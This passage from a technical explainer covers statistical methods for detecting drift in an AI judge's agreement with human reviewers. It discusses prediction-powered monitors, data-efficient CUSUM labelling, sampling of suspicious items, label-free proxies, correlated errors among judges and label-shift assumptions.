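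These gains are smaller than one might expect from the variance formula, partly because the confidence sequence also depends on the range of possible values. A label is 0 or 1, but a prediction-powered estimate with weight λ can range from −λ to 1 + λ. Zhang and colleagues have to allow for this wider range, which loosens the lower limit. They derive an approximate formula for when this loss outweighs the gain.

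The loss can be large in the running example. Suppose the permitted risk is 15%, the true disagreement rate is 25% from the start, the weight equals the correlation, and the team chooses the best setting for each monitor. Under the formula, the alarm comes about 5% later than with labels alone at a correlation of 0.5, about 5% earlier at 0.7, and 23% earlier at 0.9. A CUSUM with a simulated threshold avoids this penalty but loses the guarantee that holds for any predictor.

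GLIDE's Python library includes this kind of monitor. GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* compares it with a labels-only monitor in simulations of sudden rises of 12.5 to 22.5 points, with 40 labels in each batch of 160. The monitor with predictions detected rises of every size faster and more reliably, and both monitors rarely raised false alarms. But the simulated predictor had a correlation of 0.85 both before and after the change, and a team predicting a judge's errors couldn't count on a correlation that high or that stable.

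A slow decline is hard to detect even with a good predictor. GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* simulates an assistant whose hallucination rate stays at 28% for 15 weeks and then climbs by 35 percentage points over 30 weeks. Humans review 20 of 100 conversations a week, and the predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with the human labels. The limit is 30%, but the alarm comes only in week 38, when the true rate is about 55%. Much of this delay comes from averaging all the weeks since launch, because that average doesn't pass 30% until week 25.

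### Prediction-powered e-values

Betting monitors can use predictions as well. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, let the gambler bet on every item the judge scores, including those no human reviews. A human labels each item with probability π. If e(y) is the multiplier the gambler would receive for the true outcome and e(f) the multiplier for the predicted one, his wealth changes by a factor of

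- e(f) if no human labels the item
- e(f) + (e(y) − e(f))/π if a human does.

Dividing by π makes up for how rarely the correction occurs. On average, the factor is e(f) + π × (e(y) − e(f))/π = e(y), the factor the gambler would have received if humans had labelled everything. A fair bet therefore stays fair, and Ville's inequality still limits the chance of a false alarm.

The division also forces the gambler to make very small bets. If humans label 50 of 100,000 items, π is 0.0005. With the multipliers from the betting example, 1.67 and 0.88, he would lose more than 1,500 times his wealth on a single wrongly predicted disagreement. To keep his wealth from going negative, he has to cut his bet size, λ in the betting formula, from 0.78 to about 0.0005. He can still make progress because he now bets on 100,000 items a week instead of 50.

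This method lets the team retrain the predictor whenever new labels arrive, as long as each prediction uses only earlier data. The team can also vary π from item to item, so that humans label some kinds of items more often.

Csillag and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that identifies types of forest cover. The true cover types served as the labels, which humans would supply when checking a judge. A second model predicted whether the classifier was wrong on each item, and the monitor saw the true labels for only 0.5% of items. To simulate drift, they corrupted a growing share of the labels over time. Since the classifier didn't change, this resembles a change in human standards.

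The prediction-powered monitor detected the drift much sooner than a monitor that used the same labels without predictions. A third monitor, which treated the predictions as true, raised its alarm earliest, but this was a false alarm because the error rate had not yet passed the limit. Correcting the predictions with human labels is therefore essential, even when the predictor is good enough to speed up detection.

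In their change-point example, Csillag and colleagues suddenly changed the same classifier's error rate. They used Shekhar and Ramdas's method, which starts a new confidence sequence at every step, but built the sequences from prediction-powered e-values. This version located the change accurately, while the version that used only the labelled items found no change. The example covers one stream with an abrupt change, so it can't show the typical detection delay or how the method would handle a gradual rise in the error rate.

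The same substitution works in any procedure whose guarantee depends only on valid e-values, so a team could also use it in an e-detector.

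## Choosing which items humans label

With a good predictor, a team learns more from each human label. It can also use fewer labels by choosing when to request one and for which item. In the running example, the team has so far labelled 50 random items every week, whatever the results.

### Skipping labels while the judge looks healthy

Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, modify the CUSUM so that it needs fewer labels before a change. Their version works like this:

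1. While the score is zero or higher, a human labels the next item and the team updates the score as usual.
2. If the score falls below zero, the team stops labelling. For each item it skips, it adds a small credit μ to the score.
3. Once the credits have brought the score back to zero, labelling resumes.
4. The team raises an alarm when the score reaches the threshold.

Before any drift, humans label about μ/(μ + D<sub>0</sub>) of the items, where D<sub>0</sub> is the average amount by which a label lowers the score at baseline. To label half the items, the team sets μ equal to D<sub>0</sub>.

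In the points version of the running example (add 4 for a disagreement, subtract 1 for an agreement), the score falls by an average of 0.25 points per label at baseline. It can only go below zero by dropping from 0 to −1. With a credit of 0.25 points per skipped item, the team then skips four items to bring the score back to 0. Each spell of labelling lasts four labels on average, because the score has to lose one point at 0.25 points per label, so the team labels about half of all items. With a credit of 1/12 of a point, the team would skip 12 items each time and label about a quarter of all items.

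Skipping labels can't cause extra false alarms. Suppose an ordinary CUSUM runs on the same items and uses every label. Whenever the data-efficient score restarts from zero, the ordinary score is at zero or above, and the two then move by the same steps. The data-efficient score therefore never exceeds the ordinary one, so it can't reach the threshold first. Banerjee and Veeravalli also show that the false-alarm rate falls roughly in proportion to the share of items labelled. A team that labels half its items can lower its threshold from 37 points to about 32 and still have two years between false alarms.

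The next table assumes that the team draws 50 random items a week and has one false alarm every two years on average:

| Labelling rule | Labels per week before drift | Mean delay after a jump to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Label every item | 50 | 2.4 weeks |
| Skip four items when the score falls below zero | 25 | 2.7 weeks |
| Label a random half | 25 | 4.1 weeks |
| Skip 12 items when the score falls below zero | 12.5 | 3.5 weeks |
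| Label a random quarter | 12.5 | 6.6 weeks |

Halving the labels this way delays the alarm by about a day and a half, compared with more than a week and a half if the team halves them at random. After the jump, the score falls below zero only about eight more times on average before the alarm, so the team skips about 31 items in total, whereas random skipping discards half the evidence throughout.

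If the team would rather keep labeling 50 items a week, it could draw 100 and skip half of them while the judge is healthy. The mean delay would fall from 2.4 weeks to 1.5, but reviewers would need time to label up to 100 items a week whenever the score stayed above zero.

Banerjee and Veeravalli's simulations used normally distributed data with a jump of 0.75 standard deviations. Using half the observations delayed detection only slightly, while using a quarter delayed it by about six observations. The extra delay stayed the same as they made false alarms rarer, which agrees with their proof that the delay exceeds an ordinary CUSUM's by no more than a constant. The formula slightly overestimated the share of observations used, for example giving 26% when the simulated share was 24.8%, because a monitor can only skip whole observations.

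As the disagreement rate slowly rises, humans gradually start labelling more items again. Under the four-item rule, they label half the items at a disagreement rate of 15% and two-thirds at 17.5%. By 20%, the score no longer tends to fall, and they label almost every item.

The method assumes that the team knows how the judge will behave after it drifts. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control* (Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee, 2024) relaxes this assumption by designing the monitor for the hardest change to detect in a range of possible ones. A team that wants to catch any rise to 20% or more would design for a rise to exactly 20%.

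### Combining cheap and expensive checks

A team could use a cheaper check on the items it would otherwise skip. *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) extends the data-efficient CUSUM to two or more "experiments" that differ in cost and quality. Its example is a battery-powered intruder alarm with a motion sensor and a more accurate but more expensive video sensor.

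With two experiments, the monitor starts with the better one. When its score falls below zero, it switches to the cheaper one and keeps updating the score with those results. It switches back when the score rises above zero or when it has used a set number of cheaper observations, N. The score then restarts from zero. The worst-case delay is that of a CUSUM using only the better experiment, plus a constant that includes N. In simulations that used each experiment half the time, this method detected changes faster than choosing between the experiments with a coin toss. Lubenia and Banerjee also give a version that sometimes performs neither experiment.

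For an AI judge, the better experiment would be getting a human label, and the cheaper one would be getting a verdict from a second AI judge. The main difficulty is the assumption that either experiment can detect the change. Comparing the two judges may well reveal that a provider has made the first one stricter, but it can't reveal a change in human standards, and it may miss new kinds of items on which both judges make the same mistake.

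The limit N keeps a poor second judge from doing much damage. If the second judge is useless and N is four, the monitor uses it for at most four checks before returning to human labels, so it does at least as well as a monitor that skips four items. An update to the second judge is also fairly harmless, because only human labels can take the score from zero to the threshold. A faulty second judge can waste human labels but can't cause an alarm by itself.

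The method's assumptions about cost fit this setting less well. Lubenia and Banerjee assume that the team performs one experiment at a time and has reason to ration each one. A second AI judge is cheap enough to run on every item, including those that humans label, and the team can combine the results as in prediction-powered inference. The method would better suit a team with two kinds of human reviewer, such as general staff and medical specialists, because both can notice a change in the judge and the specialists' time is scarce. The team would still need to know each group's disagreement rate before and after the drift. A follow-up, *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (2026), addresses the case where the rates after the drift are unknown.

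### Why suspicious items make a judge look worse

The rules so far determine when humans label items, but the items are still chosen at random. Humans could instead label the items on which the judge is most likely to be wrong. Suppose that 20% of items look suspicious, because the judge reports low confidence or a second judge disagrees with it. Humans disagree with the judge on 45% of these and on 7.5% of the rest, which gives the usual 15% overall.

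If the team switches from random items to 35 suspicious and 15 ordinary ones a week, it should expect 35 × 45% + 15 × 7.5% = 16.9 disagreements, or 34% of the week's labels. The CUSUM would raise an alarm after about 50 labels even though the judge hasn't changed.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects this. The team divides each result by the chance that its item had of being selected, so that each label stands for the right number of items. With 100,000 items a week, a suspicious item has a 35 in 20,000 chance of selection, so its label stands for 571 items. An ordinary item has a 15 in 80,000 chance, so its label stands for 5,333. The expected estimate is then

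(15.75 × 571 + 1.125 × 5,333) / 100,000 = 15%

The average is now right, but it depends heavily on a few labels. One disagreement on an ordinary item raises the weekly estimate by 5.3 points, while one on a suspicious item raises it by only 0.6. The table shows how the precision depends on the split:

| Suspicious and ordinary items labelled | Unweighted disagreement rate | Standard error after weighting | Random labels with the same precision |
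|---|---|---|---|
| 50 chosen purely at random | 15% | 5.0 points | 50 |
| 10 and 40 | 15% | 4.6 points | 61 |
| 16 and 34 | 19.5% | 4.4 points | 66 |
| 35 and 15 | 34% | 5.7 points | 39 |
| 45 and 5 | 41% | 9.5 points | 14 |

The second row is stratified sampling in proportion to the size of each group. It needs no weights, and it removes the chance variation in how many suspicious items the team draws. The third row is the best possible split, which takes labels from each group in proportion to the group's size times the standard deviation of its labels. Going much beyond that split makes the estimate worse than random sampling.

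Another reason to label ordinary items is that a large decline will almost always show up among them. For suspicious items alone to raise the overall disagreement rate from 15% to 25%, humans would have to disagree with the judge on 95% of them. Ordinary items alone could produce the same increase if their disagreement rate rose from 7.5% to 20%.

A team can also avoid weights by comparing each label with the baseline for its own group. A CUSUM set to detect a rise from 7.5% to 20% among ordinary items would add 0.98 for each disagreement and subtract 0.145 for each agreement. If the drift took that form, stratified sampling with 40 ordinary items would give an average of 0.064 units of evidence per label, counting suspicious items as zero, compared with 0.034 for a pooled CUSUM. With only 15 ordinary items, the average for the ordinary-item CUSUM would fall to 0.024. However, the team has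 to estimate two baselines, and would need a separate CUSUM to detect a change confined to suspicious items.

### Does uncertainty-driven sampling help?

A team could also give every item its own chance of selection instead of using two groups. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) explains that, in theory, this chance should be proportional to the typical size of the predictor's error on that kind of item. Nobody knows those errors in advance, so researchers use the predictor's own uncertainty instead. If a model gives an item probability p of a "yes" label, a common uncertainty score is twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) uses this score and mixes in some uniform sampling so that every item could be selected.

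The mixing matters because a confident predictor can be wrong. If the predictor gives an item a very small chance of selection, and a human labels that item and disagrees, that item gets a very large weight. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) proves that a betting monitor stays valid when an algorithm chooses which items to label, provided that every item has at least a fixed minimum chance of selection.

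Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, tested how much the uncertainty scores contribute. They started from a scheme by Zrnic and Candès that mixes the uncertainty score and a constant selection rate with equal weight. On a post-election survey, using the constant rate alone gave slightly narrower confidence intervals than the mixture. On politeness ratings, wine reviews and artificial data, the constant rate did about as well as the mixture and sometimes slightly better.

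They also proved that if the selection rule can't use the current item's features, the best strategy is to label at the highest constant rate the budget allows, regardless of past uncertainty. The proof doesn't cover rules that use the current item's features, so the evidence against those comes only from the four datasets. Both schemes beat a baseline with a fixed predictor. Since the constant-rate scheme kept retraining its predictor, retraining probably accounts for most of that gain.

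The running example suggests why optimizing the choice of items helps so little. Even if the team knew both groups' disagreement rates exactly, moving from the proportional split to the best one would raise the value of 50 labels only from 61 to 66. Most of the benefit comes from knowing which items are suspicious, and prediction-powered inference gets that benefit from a random sample too. The rule in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* is designed never to be worse than uniform sampling, which makes it safer, but the possible gain is still small, so random or proportional sampling is the better choice for routine monitoring.

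### Following a change to one topic

Choosing which items humans label makes more sense when the judge may have changed on only one topic. Yi and Yang (2025), in *Change detection with adaptive sampling for binary responses*, study a system with two production lines and yes/no results, where one line may have gone wrong. After one observation from each line, their method takes the next from the line with stronger signs of a change 75% of the time, and from the other line otherwise.

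They calculated the chance of detecting the change after a fixed number of observations. With a baseline rate of 15% on both lines, as in the running example, the results included:

| Total observations | New rate on one line | Detected with an equal split | Detected with adaptive sampling | False-alarm rate per line, equal and adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30% | 11% | 16% | 0.13% and 0.17% |
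| 40 | 40% | 41% | 54% | 0.13% and 0.17% |
| 100 | 30% | 32% | 55% | 0.10% and 0.27% |
| 100 | 40% | 84% | 96% | 0.10% and 0.27% |

Part of adaptive sampling's advantage at 100 observations comes from its higher false-alarm rate. The comparison at 40 observations is fairer, and adaptive sampling still did better. With ten, it had no consistent advantage because there was too little evidence to show which line had changed. Neither method detected small changes well. When one line rose from 15% to 20%, adaptive sampling detected the change only 4% of the time with 100 observations.

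With many topics, a team also has to keep checking those that seem fine. Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, split each period's labels between inputs similar to those with large past errors and regions that nobody has checked recently. The longer a region has gone unchecked, the more likely the method is to accept it for labelling. EWMA charts then monitor the errors. Pyeon and colleagues report that, on artificial data and UK electricity prices, the method detected local drift with fewer labels than other methods.

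Their method needs adjusting before a team uses it on a judge, because it favours regions with large errors whether or not those errors have grown. If a judge has always disagreed with humans on 40% of legal questions, the method would keep choosing legal questions for humans to label. The team should instead look for topics where disagreement has risen above its baseline for that topic.

### Late and missing labels

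A rule that uses earlier verdicts to decide which items to label next needs those verdicts quickly. At 50 items a week, a verdict that takes two working days arrives 20 items later, too late for a rule that skips four. The team could instead treat each week's labels as a single step. A typical healthy week, with 7.5 disagreements in 50, would take the points score from 0 to −12.5. At a credit of 0.25 points per skipped item, the team could then skip the next 50 items, or one week of labelling.

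If a week happened to have only five disagreements, the score would fall to −25 and monitoring would pause for two weeks. Banerjee and Veeravalli's method includes an optional limit on how far the score can fall, which the team could use to keep every pause to one week. For some kinds of data the limit is essential, because a single observation that strongly suggests no drift could otherwise pause monitoring for an arbitrarily long time.

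Labels can also arrive in a misleading order. Suppose that reviewers return agreements the same day but send each disagreement to a colleague for a second opinion, which takes a week. If the team doubles its labelling from 50 items a week to 100, that week's results will contain 85 agreements from the new items but only 7.5 disagreements from the previous week's items. The disagreement rate will seem to drop from 15% to 8%. A rule that switches labelling on and off would keep causing this distortion. To avoid it, the team should process items in the order it drew them and wait until each batch is complete.

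Reviewers don't label every item. If they skip half of the suspicious items because those items are difficult, the observed disagreement rate falls from 15% to 11.7%, which could hide a real rise of about three points. The team should record which items reviewers skip and check whether the share of skipped items is growing.

### When the judge decides what humans see

In many products, the judge selects the items for review. A team might have people check only the outputs that the judge fails, because it is about to block them. This selection can make a declining judge look better.

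Reviewing only failed outputs would hide part of the change in the lenient judge from the comparison of agreement measures. At baseline, the judge fails 20% of all outputs, 7.5 percentage points of them wrongly, so reviewers disagree with 37.5% of its fail verdicts. After it becomes lenient, it fails only 9%, 2 points of them wrongly, and the disagreement rate drops to 22%. The share of its pass verdicts that humans would reverse rises from 9% to 14%, but reviewers never see those outputs. Weighting can't correct this, because passed outputs have no chance of selection. The team has to send reviewers a random sample of them.

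Medicine has a harder version of this problem. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) considers algorithms that predict, for example, which patients will develop septic shock. Doctors give extra treatment to patients with a high predicted risk, and the treatment may prevent the outcome. Only untreated patients show whether a prediction was right, and most of them had a low predicted risk.

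Feng and colleagues recommend monitoring accuracy among patients with the same predicted risk instead of overall accuracy. They prove that the monitor can then use only untreated patients under either of two conditions. The first is that doctors' decisions about whom to treat, among patients with the same predicted risk, are unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. The second is that any bias from those decisions stays constant over time. If doctors also consider other recorded factors, the monitor can account for them.

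Their monitor is a CUSUM for the relationship between predicted risk and actual outcomes. It estimates the baseline using only earlier patients and sets its alarm limit by simulating outcomes as if nothing had changed. In simulations, they compared it with a CUSUM that used inverse-probability weights. When doctors trusted the algorithm strongly, almost no high-risk patients went untreated, and the weighted CUSUM never detected the change, even though the researchers had given it the exact selection probabilities. The new monitor still detected changes, but took longer as trust increased.

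Feng and colleagues also tested it on records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea after an operation. Monitoring began in December 2019, with a 20% limit on the chance of a false alarm, and the alarm came in late 2020. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, so a real decline is plausible. But they assumed that the first of their two conditions held in this test and could not confirm it.

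A team with an AI judge can meet that condition by picking items at random among those with the same verdict, because selection then can't depend on whether a human would agree. It can then run one CUSUM on the disagreement rate for passed outputs and another for failed ones. The condition would probably fail if users' complaints determined which outputs people reviewed, because users complain most about the judge's mistakes. Even with random selection, both disagreement rates can change when failures become more or less common, as kappa does.

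The judge's verdict can also lead to changes in the item being judged. At Netflix, the system revises a message after the judge fails it. A reviewer who sees only the revised message can't tell whether the verdict was right, so the team needs to save the original for labelling. The team should also hide the verdict from reviewers, who might otherwise defer to it and make the disagreement rate look lower than it is.

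## Warning signs that need no human labels

In the running example, humans label only 50 of the 100,000 items that the judge scores each week. A proxy statistic is a possible sign of drift that a team can compute without human labels, such as the share of items the judge fails. Proxies are precise because they can use every scored item. The judge's weekly fail rate has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, compared with five points for a disagreement rate based on 50 labels. But a proxy can stay level while the judge's agreement with humans declines, or jump when agreement hasn't changed.

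### Shifts in the items

A team can check whether this week's items resemble the ones it used to validate the judge. Cobb and Van Looveren describe one method, which is to train a classifier to tell old items from new ones. If the classifier sorts items it wasn't trained on better than chance, the items have changed. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) turns this kind of comparison into a bet based on a guess about how the text has changed, and keeps revising that guess. As few as 30 reference items were enough to control false alarms. The tests included data from an AI system that writes clinical notes.

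These detectors rarely miss a large shift. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports alarms in all 800 test streams whose inputs changed. It counts 106 of those streams as failures only because the detector raised an alarm before the change or on a matching stream with no change.

Harmless shifts are a bigger problem. Cobb and Van Looveren give the example of a model that identifies animals in photographs taken day and night. Any batch of night-time photographs differs from the full reference set, so a strict test would raise an alarm every evening. The items a judge evaluates also vary by hour, season and customer.

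Monitoring the items for shifts can reveal a new topic or an upgrade to the judged system, but it can't show whether the judge handles the new items well. It also can't detect a new version of the judge or a new human standard, because neither changes the items.

### Shifts in the judge's scores

Another proxy compares the judge's current scores with its scores at baseline. A common measure is the population stability index, or PSI:

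PSI = Σ (a<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>) ln(a<sub>i</sub>/b<sub>i</sub>)

Here b<sub>i</sub> is the share of scores in band i at baseline and a<sub>i</sub> is the share now. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives 0.2 as a common alarm level in industry.

The lenient judge described earlier now fails 9% of outputs, down from 20%, but its PSI is only 0.10, half the usual alarm level. The erratic judge still fails 20%, so its PSI is zero.

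A significance test has the opposite fault. With 100,000 items a week, it would easily detect the lenient judge, but it would also flag a half-point change too small to matter. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every such test gave a highly significant result but none of the shifts mattered in practice. A team should base its threshold on the size of the change.

The score distribution is most useful for noticing that the judge model has been replaced. GPT-5.5 scored research proposals about 0.7 standard deviations lower than GPT-5.4 did, and at 100,000 items a week a shift that large would be obvious within an hour. But scores can also fall because the product got worse, and they don't change when human standards do.

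### Confidence

Some teams ask the judge how confident it is, and others use the probability that the model assigns to its verdict. Either figure can help identify doubtful verdicts. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a judge agreed with human annotators 92.8% of the time when it gave the highest confidence score, 5, but only about as often as chance when it gave a 2 or 3.

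A model's confidence can also reflect how much people disagree with one another. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that, on one dataset, human annotators agreed more on items where a model put most of its probability on a single answer. The pattern was clear for two models and weaker for a third, and it was less consistent on a second dataset.

If a judge is well calibrated, its average confidence equals its expected accuracy, so a fall in average confidence from 85% to 75% would suggest that the items had become harder. This works only while the judge stays well calibrated. A new version of the judge may be more confident and less accurate, and an unchanged judge will stay just as confident after humans adopt a stricter standard.

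### Consistency when asked twice

A team can also send the judge the same item twice and count how often the verdict changes. Suppose the judge in the running example always repeats its verdicts at baseline, then starts flipping some of them at random. It would have to flip about 14% of its verdicts to raise the disagreement rate from 15% to 25%. Its two verdicts would then differ on about 24% of repeated items, which a few dozen repeats would usually reveal.

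If the extra errors are systematic, the judge makes the same ones both times and its consistency stays perfect. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small judges each score 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, yet its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average human score and averaged 23 points higher. Qwen2.5 7B was less consistent (92.3%) but correlated better with the human scores (0.340). The nine human raters agreed very closely with one another, so noise in their scores can't explain why the judges differed from them.

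Both judges were weak by current standards, and a small GPT-2 model wrote the answers, so the correlations are weak evidence about how a strong judge would behave. The separation between consistency and accuracy is still relevant to drift, because a judge that becomes more lenient or stricter can apply its new standard very consistently.

A team can learn more by slightly changing the question it gives an evaluator than by repeating it exactly. It can swap the order of two answers or reword the instructions, then check whether the verdict changes. This can reveal a new position bias, but not a bias that produces the same verdict for both versions.

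### Disagreement with other judges

A second judge may catch errors that the first makes consistently, unless it makes them too. Recent measurements show that judges share many errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was φ = 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

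k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Stronger judges may share even more errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. The three models come from different companies and averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation between the errors of frontier judges and those of small open-weight judges was only 0.07. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language-model judges also repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of judge.

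A correlation of 0.56 would hide most of the judge's errors in the running example. If two judges each disagree with humans on 15% of items, they are both wrong on

0.15² + 0.56 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 9.4%

of items. The second judge therefore makes 63% of the first judge's errors too, and the two judges differ on only about 11% of items. Suppose that the first judge's disagreement rate with humans now rises to 25%. If an update caused the new errors and the second judge gets those items right, the rate at which the judges differ rises to 21%. If a new kind of item fools both judges, it stays at 11%. It also stays at 11% if humans change their standard, unless the second judge happens to follow the new one.

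A weaker second judge would share fewer errors with the first, but many of their disagreements would come from its own mistakes, so the team would have to watch for a rise above the usual rate of disagreement.

Differences between judges also partly reflect how ambiguous the items are. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that models disagree with one another much more on texts that divide human coders. In Kohli's test, disagreement within the panel had a correlation of only 0.30 with disagreement among humans. A split vote was still a useful warning, because the panel's majority was wrong on 37% of the items with split votes and 9% of those with unanimous votes.

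### How well the signals predict errors

In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) compared how well several of these signals predict which of a panel's majority verdicts are wrong. They used five test sets, each with a panel of 5 to 17 judges. Their own score combines three signals: how uncertain the panel is, how far each judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' answers suggest, and how much verdicts change when the question changes.

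The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Test set | Wrong verdicts overall | AUROC: confidence | AUROC: split votes | AUROC: combined score | Wrong verdicts in the half that looks safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34% | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 20% |
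| HaluEval | 19% | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 8% |
| MMLU | 23% | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 6% |
| LLMBar | 37% | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 24% |
| LLMEval² | 21% | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 16% |

The combined score did best on every set, though the last two had only 83 and 40 test items. It still missed many errors. On Chatbot Arena, which records people's preferences, more than a quarter of the wrong verdicts were in the half that the score rated safest.

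These results are about ranking items within a fixed dataset. Neither Ba and colleagues nor the studies of shared errors tested whether the average risk score rises when a panel's accuracy falls over time. A signal can rank items well and still miss drift if the new errors occur on items that look safe.

### Two worlds that look the same

Adding more proxies can't solve this problem completely. Suppose that humans and the judge each fail 20% of outputs and disagree on 15%, and that half of the disagreements are outputs the judge wrongly passes. Humans then reject 9% of what the judge approves. If they instead rejected a third of what it approves, the disagreement rate would be 34%, even with exactly the same items and judge outputs.

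This could happen if reviewers adopted a stricter guideline, or if a law changed and the judge kept approving answers that were correct before the change.

Every proxy has the same value in both worlds. The items, the scores, the judge's confidence and its answers to repeated questions are identical, and other judges give the same verdicts because they see the same items. If a monitor has a 5% chance of raising an alarm in the first world, it has exactly a 5% chance in the second, however it combines the proxies. By contrast, 50 human labels would show an average of 17 disagreements in the second world, compared with 7.5 in the first. The weekly rule that requires 13 disagreements would raise an alarm there in about nine weeks out of ten.

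Solozobov ran a version of this case on 1.37 million loans. When he changed the outcomes but not the applicants' details, all four of his proxies stayed exactly the same. This result was guaranteed because none of the proxies used the outcomes, so the test confirms the logic but adds no evidence about how often such changes occur.

In practice, the correct answers and the items often change together. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that a label-free method can still detect a change in the correct answers when this happens. For example, a new law might change the correct answers and also prompt users to ask new questions. However, a team can't count on the items changing too.

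### Why even labels don't make detection universal

In *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) call a detector universal if, given enough data, it gives correct alarms for every possible stream. Such a detector exists for changes in the items, but not for changes in how the correct answers depend on the items, even if every item has a label.

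Their proof concerns detectors that watch a model's errors. For any class of models with limited complexity, they construct a stream in which the correct answers change but the best model in the class and its error rate stay the same. In a second stream, the best model changes because the mix of items does, even though the correct answer to each item stays the same. A judge could show the first pattern if it got worse on legal questions and improved by the same amount on medical ones.

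A CUSUM of human disagreements is still useful despite this theorem, because a team normally wants to know whether the judge's overall disagreement rate has risen, and the labels measure that directly. However, a steady rate doesn't prove that nothing has changed, and a rise doesn't prove that the judge or the human standard has changed.

Hinder and colleagues also tested a label-free detector on streams in which the correct answers changed once, at the same time as a change in the items. It raised an average of 0.66 to 1.00 alerts for that change, depending on the dataset, and few when nothing had changed. But it also raised two to four alerts per stream for changes that affected only the items. The detector was good at detecting changes but did not distinguish those that affected the correct answers from those that affected only the items.

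### Assuming that only the mix has changed

Researchers can restore label-free detection by assuming that some kinds of change don't happen. Under one common assumption, called label shift, the classes become more or less frequent but each class looks the same as before. Evans and G'Sell (2021), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, give the example of a dengue fever outbreak, in which more patients have the disease but its symptoms don't change. A classifier's scores are then enough to detect the outbreak without confirmed diagnoses.

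Their method is a CUSUM with an estimated likelihood ratio. To test for a rise in the share of positive cases from 25% to 50%, it multiplies the evidence for that rise by 0.67 + 1.33a at each new case, where a is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the case is positive. A case with a = 0.25 leaves the evidence unchanged.

For an AI judge, the classes are the outputs that humans would pass and those they would fail. Recall the judge that wrongly fails 10% of good outputs and wrongly passes 30% of bad ones. When the share of bad outputs rises from 25% to 50%, the judge's own fail rate rises from 25% to 40%. Under label shift, the team can work backwards from the 40%:

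share of bad outputs = (40% − 10%) / (70% − 10%) = 50%

This correctly implies that the disagreement rate has risen from 15% to 20%. A CUSUM on the judge's verdicts, tuned to this change and to one false alarm every two years, would detect it after about 225 items, or in less than half an hour.

But suppose that the outputs haven't changed and an update has made the judge wrongly fail 30% of good outputs. Its fail rate is again 40%, so the calculation again gives a disagreement rate of 20%, but the true rate is 30%. The assumption fails whenever the judge changes, humans revise their standard, or a new kind of bad output appears. It is reasonable only when a familiar fault becomes more common, such as after a software bug.

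### Estimating errors with a second model

The most developed reply to the lack of labels comes from Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They adapt Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk monitor by replacing each true error with an estimate. Their method works as follows:

1. Using labelled data, train a second model to predict how large the monitored model's error will be on each item.
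2. On separate labelled data, choose a cut-off that separates high-error items from low-error ones, keeping false flags below 20% of all flags.
3. In use, flag every item whose predicted error is above the cut-off, and track the share of flagged items with a confidence sequence.
4. Subtract the share of false flags found in step 2, and raise an alarm if the result is clearly above the baseline share of correct flags.

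The cut-off matters because the second model predicts errors poorly. It explained less than 30% of their variance, but it could still put many of the largest errors above the cut-off. Averaging the predicted errors would be simpler, but it would make the monitor depend on their exact sizes.

Amoukou and colleagues tested both versions on thousands of artificial shifts. They removed a group from a model's training data, such as houses with low values of some feature, and gradually brought it back during monitoring. They counted a shift as harmful if the same monitor would have raised an alarm with the true errors:

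| Test | Method | Harmful shifts detected | False alarms among all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shifts | Calibrated cut-off | 83% | 11% |
| Artificial shifts | Average predicted error | 67% | 41% |
| US census data, other states and years | Calibrated cut-off | 48% | 2% |
| US census data, other states and years | Average predicted error | 1% | 19% |

They also compared the method with Detectron, which trains a new classifier to agree with the old one on familiar data and disagree on new data. With the largest samples, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. The new method detected 74%, with 4% false alarms.

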